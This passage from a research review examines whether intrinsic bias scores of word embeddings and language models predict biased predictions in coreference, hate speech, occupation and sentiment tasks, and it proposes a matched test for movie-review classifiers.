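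They chose the hateful attribute words by hand from the 40 highest-scoring words that occurred in at least ten tweets. They used a similar method to find words typical of harmless tweets, tweets about men or women, and white-sounding or African American-sounding tweets.

They then generated 45 embeddings with different levels of bias, using the same two methods as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues. These are the rank correlations with the new word lists, where F1 combines precision and recall:

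| Difference between groups | WEAT, word2vec | WEAT, fastText | RNSB, word2vec | RNSB, fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, ambiguous sentences, F1 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Coreference, unambiguous sentences, F1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Hate speech, gender, precision | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.08 |
| Hate speech, gender, recall | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Hate speech, race, precision | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
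| Hate speech, race, recall | −0.20 | −0.13 | −0.15 | 0.05 |

With the standard WEAT lists, the correlations for coreference were all between −0.22 and 0.11. Matching the words produced a strong correlation where there had been almost none.

However, Katô and Miyao changed the debiasing along with the measurement, using expanded versions of the new lists for both. In the comparison with the standard lists, they had modified the embeddings with words about careers, mathematics and the arts, which may have barely affected the links between jobs and pronouns. The strong correlations show that WEAT can track application bias when a researcher both changes and measures the relevant associations, but not how well it would track that bias if the debiasing had targeted other words.

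Even when embedding scores correlate strongly with bias in predictions, a system with a low score can still make biased predictions. At a WEAT value of 0, the coreference systems still had an F1 difference of around 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Katô and Miyao warn that replacing the application test with WEAT could lead researchers to underestimate bias.

### Why hate speech gave weaker results

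The hate speech correlations are weak, but 15 of the 16 in the table have the sign Katô and Miyao expected. If an embedding links male words with hateful ones, the classifier should flag more tweets about men. It then catches more hateful tweets, which raises recall, but also flags more harmless ones, which lowers precision. For race, the word lists are reversed, so the expected signs are too.

The 16 results are far from independent because they share many embeddings and classifiers. Only one is statistically significant at the 5% level, but a test with 45 embeddings would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time, so the data are consistent with either a weak link or none. Katô and Miyao found the correlations smaller than they expected.

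They suggest that the tasks differ in kind. WinoBias tests which job a system links to a pronoun, and WEAT measures nearly the same thing. Hate speech detection depends on the whole tweet, because a tweet may contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

Movie review classification resembles hate speech detection in this respect, since a reviewer can call a film "terrifying" as praise. A test that swaps group words is closer to WinoBias, though, because the rest of the text stays the same. In a linear classifier that averages word vectors, the effect of a swap depends only on the two group words, the classifier's weights and the length of the review. An embedding measure that used similar weights should predict that effect well. The correlation should therefore be stronger for swaps in movie reviews than for performance gaps in hate speech detection, but nobody appears to have tested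 this.

### How hard debiasing can widen a gap

Prost and colleagues found that hard debiasing made their occupation classifier less fair. They used 397,340 online biographies of 18 to 194 tokens and trained a recurrent network on frozen GloVe vectors to predict which of 28 occupations each person had. To measure fairness, they compared the shares of women and men classified correctly in each occupation, then averaged the differences.

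One study compared hard debiasing with "strong debiasing", which also removes the gender component from words like "he" and "she". Equalising then gives both words of a pair the same vector.

| Embedding | Accuracy | Gap between women and men | Gender recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Original GloVe, gender words deleted from text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
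| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Hard debiasing widened the gap by 31%, while strong debiasing narrowed it by 24% with almost no loss of accuracy. The last column shows how often a separate classifier correctly predicted a person's gender from the network's internal representation of the biography.

As an explanation, Prost and colleagues propose that neutral words normally hide the gender signal. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their gender components vary for many reasons besides the person's gender. Biographies of men and women overlapped heavily when the researchers averaged the components of all words, but separated clearly when they averaged only those of the gender-specific words.

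Suppose a biography has 100 words, five of which are gendered, each with a component of +0.4 for women or −0.4 for men. These five words shift the biography's average up or down by 0.02. If the contribution of the 95 neutral words varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.04, the sign of the average matches the person's gender only 69% of the time. Hard debiasing sets the neutral words' contribution to zero, so the sign always matches.

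This mechanism probably doesn't fully explain the wider gap. Gender recovery rose only from 86% to 88%, presumably because the network could already pick out words like "he" and "she". Prost and colleagues also removed the gender component from every word without equalising the pairs, and the gap, at 0.103, was still wider than with the original vectors. They suspect that explicit gender words still differed in directions other than the one removed, which would explain why a gap remained but not why it grew. They report one figure per embedding, so some of the increase may be due to chance differences between training runs.

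Replacing both words of each pair with their average, without removing the gender component from other words, narrowed the gap to 0.080. That is half the reduction that strong debiasing achieved. This benefit carries over to movie reviews, because swapping two words with identical vectors can't change a prediction. Mapping all names to one word works the same way. But reviews of films about women could still get different scores because of their other words.

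The harmful effect of hard debiasing may carry over less well to movie reviews, because gender was a good clue to occupation in the biographies. About 91% of the nurses in the biographies were women and 85% of the surgeons were men, assuming that the column headings in the paper's table are swapped. A network that detects gender more easily can use it to guess these occupations. In Jentzsch and Turan's movie review classifiers, most gaps between male and female versions of a review were below half a percentage point, which suggests that gender helped them little.

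### Pretrained language models

Since BERT, researchers have asked the same question about pretrained language models. Developers usually fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on a specific task. Fine-tuning can change the model's internal vectors, so the results are closer to those from a trainable embedding than from a frozen one.

Early studies disagreed on whether reducing a model's bias makes its predictions on a later task fairer. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that when models learned one or more tasks with a bias-reducing objective, the benefit could carry over to a new task learned without one, in tests on hate speech, toxicity, occupations and coreference. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022) reports that reducing a model's bias before fine-tuning did little to reduce bias in two classification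 tasks, and that biases in the fine-tuning data explained later differences between groups better than the model's earlier bias did.

In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) debiased BERT and ALBERT with three methods and fine-tuned them to classify occupations and toxic comments. They measured both a performance gap and the effect of swapping gender words. None of the methods significantly narrowed the performance gap on its own. Deleting or swapping gender words in the fine-tuning data narrowed it more.

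But Sent-debias, which applies a form of hard debiasing to the vector for a whole text, significantly reduced the effect of swaps. The same method can therefore reduce the effect of swaps without reducing a performance gap, which is a reason not to use the weak hate speech results to predict the results of swaps in movie reviews. Tokpo and colleagues also found that Sent-debias improved one measure of bias inside BERT and worsened a second, while another method, Context-debias, did the reverse.

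With larger models, developers often write a prompt instead of fine-tuning. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' gender bias across 40 occupations with and without a task prompt, using the same measure for both. The correlations between the two were at least 0.94, which shows that the same occupations remained biased in the same direction. The study didn't debias the underlying models, so it doesn't show what effect that would have. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the bias. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, average bias fell from 37% to 28% with a prompt that contained no examples.

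Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, trained three language models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. This reduced the difference between the two probabilities by 85% to 93%. They then used the models to predict income, employment and credit risk from descriptions of people.

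In one version of the test, Arzaghi and colleagues froze the language model and trained a logistic regression on its vectors, much as a developer might do with a frozen word embedding. In 24 of 27 comparisons, the debiased model had a smaller gap between women and men than the original, but many of the improvements were tiny. On the income task, the difference in how often the classifier predicted a high income for men and women fell by 0.003 or less, from about 0.30. The descriptions stated each person's sex and occupation, and the classifier learned from real incomes, so most of this gap probably came from the task data. Arzaghi and colleagues note that they did not establish a direct or monotonic relationship between bias in the model and fairness in the task.

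Recent work such as *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) still uses sentiment analysis to check performance, and measures application bias on biographies, sentence similarity and inference. *Task-Adaptive Debiasing with SCM for Sentiment Analysis* (2025) aims for fairer sentiment predictions, but it applies the correction while training the classifier, so it does not address whether a correction made beforehand would survive training. It debiases more strongly on examples with strong stereotypical cues, which it identifies from word ratings for warmth and competence.

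### A matched test for movie reviews

A matched test would use the same group words to debias the embedding, measure its bias and run the swaps. It would also include names that the debiasing method had not seen, to show whether any benefit extends beyond the words used for debiasing. The sentiment words should come from the reviews. Ranking words by their PMI with positive and negative labels would replace general terms like "freedom" and "abuse" with words that film critics use.

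For a linear classifier, a version of RNSB with weights learned from reviews might be a better predictor than WEAT. Researchers could learn these weights from half of the training reviews and use them to score the group words, keeping the size of the difference instead of dividing it by a sum. They would then train the classifiers for the swap test on the other half, so that the measure and the outcome don't share training data.

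Researchers should test embeddings with a wide range of bias, including some deliberately made more biased, and at least some should produce a consistent prediction gap before debiasing. With 45 embeddings, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4. They would need about 85 to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. They should also analyse each debiasing method separately, since pooling two methods hid opposite trends in English hate speech detection.

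Each embedding needs several classifiers, because random variation between training runs weakens any correlation. Suppose the true gaps of the embeddings have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and retraining adds random variation of 2 points. Even a perfect measure of embedding bias would have a correlation of only 0.45 with the gaps of single classifiers. Averaging over 15 classifiers per embedding, the number Popović and colleagues trained, would raise this to 0.89.

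The swaps should take place in full reviews as well as short sentences. *BTC-SAM* (2025) produces varied short tests by having a language model write sentences about members of one group and then rewrite them for another. Such sentences could supplement full reviews but not replace them.

To test whether the classifier also makes more errors on films about women, researchers would need to know which reviews are about such films. They could label the 25,000 IMDB test reviews by hand according to the gender of the main characters, much as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues labelled the targets of 10,000 test tweets.
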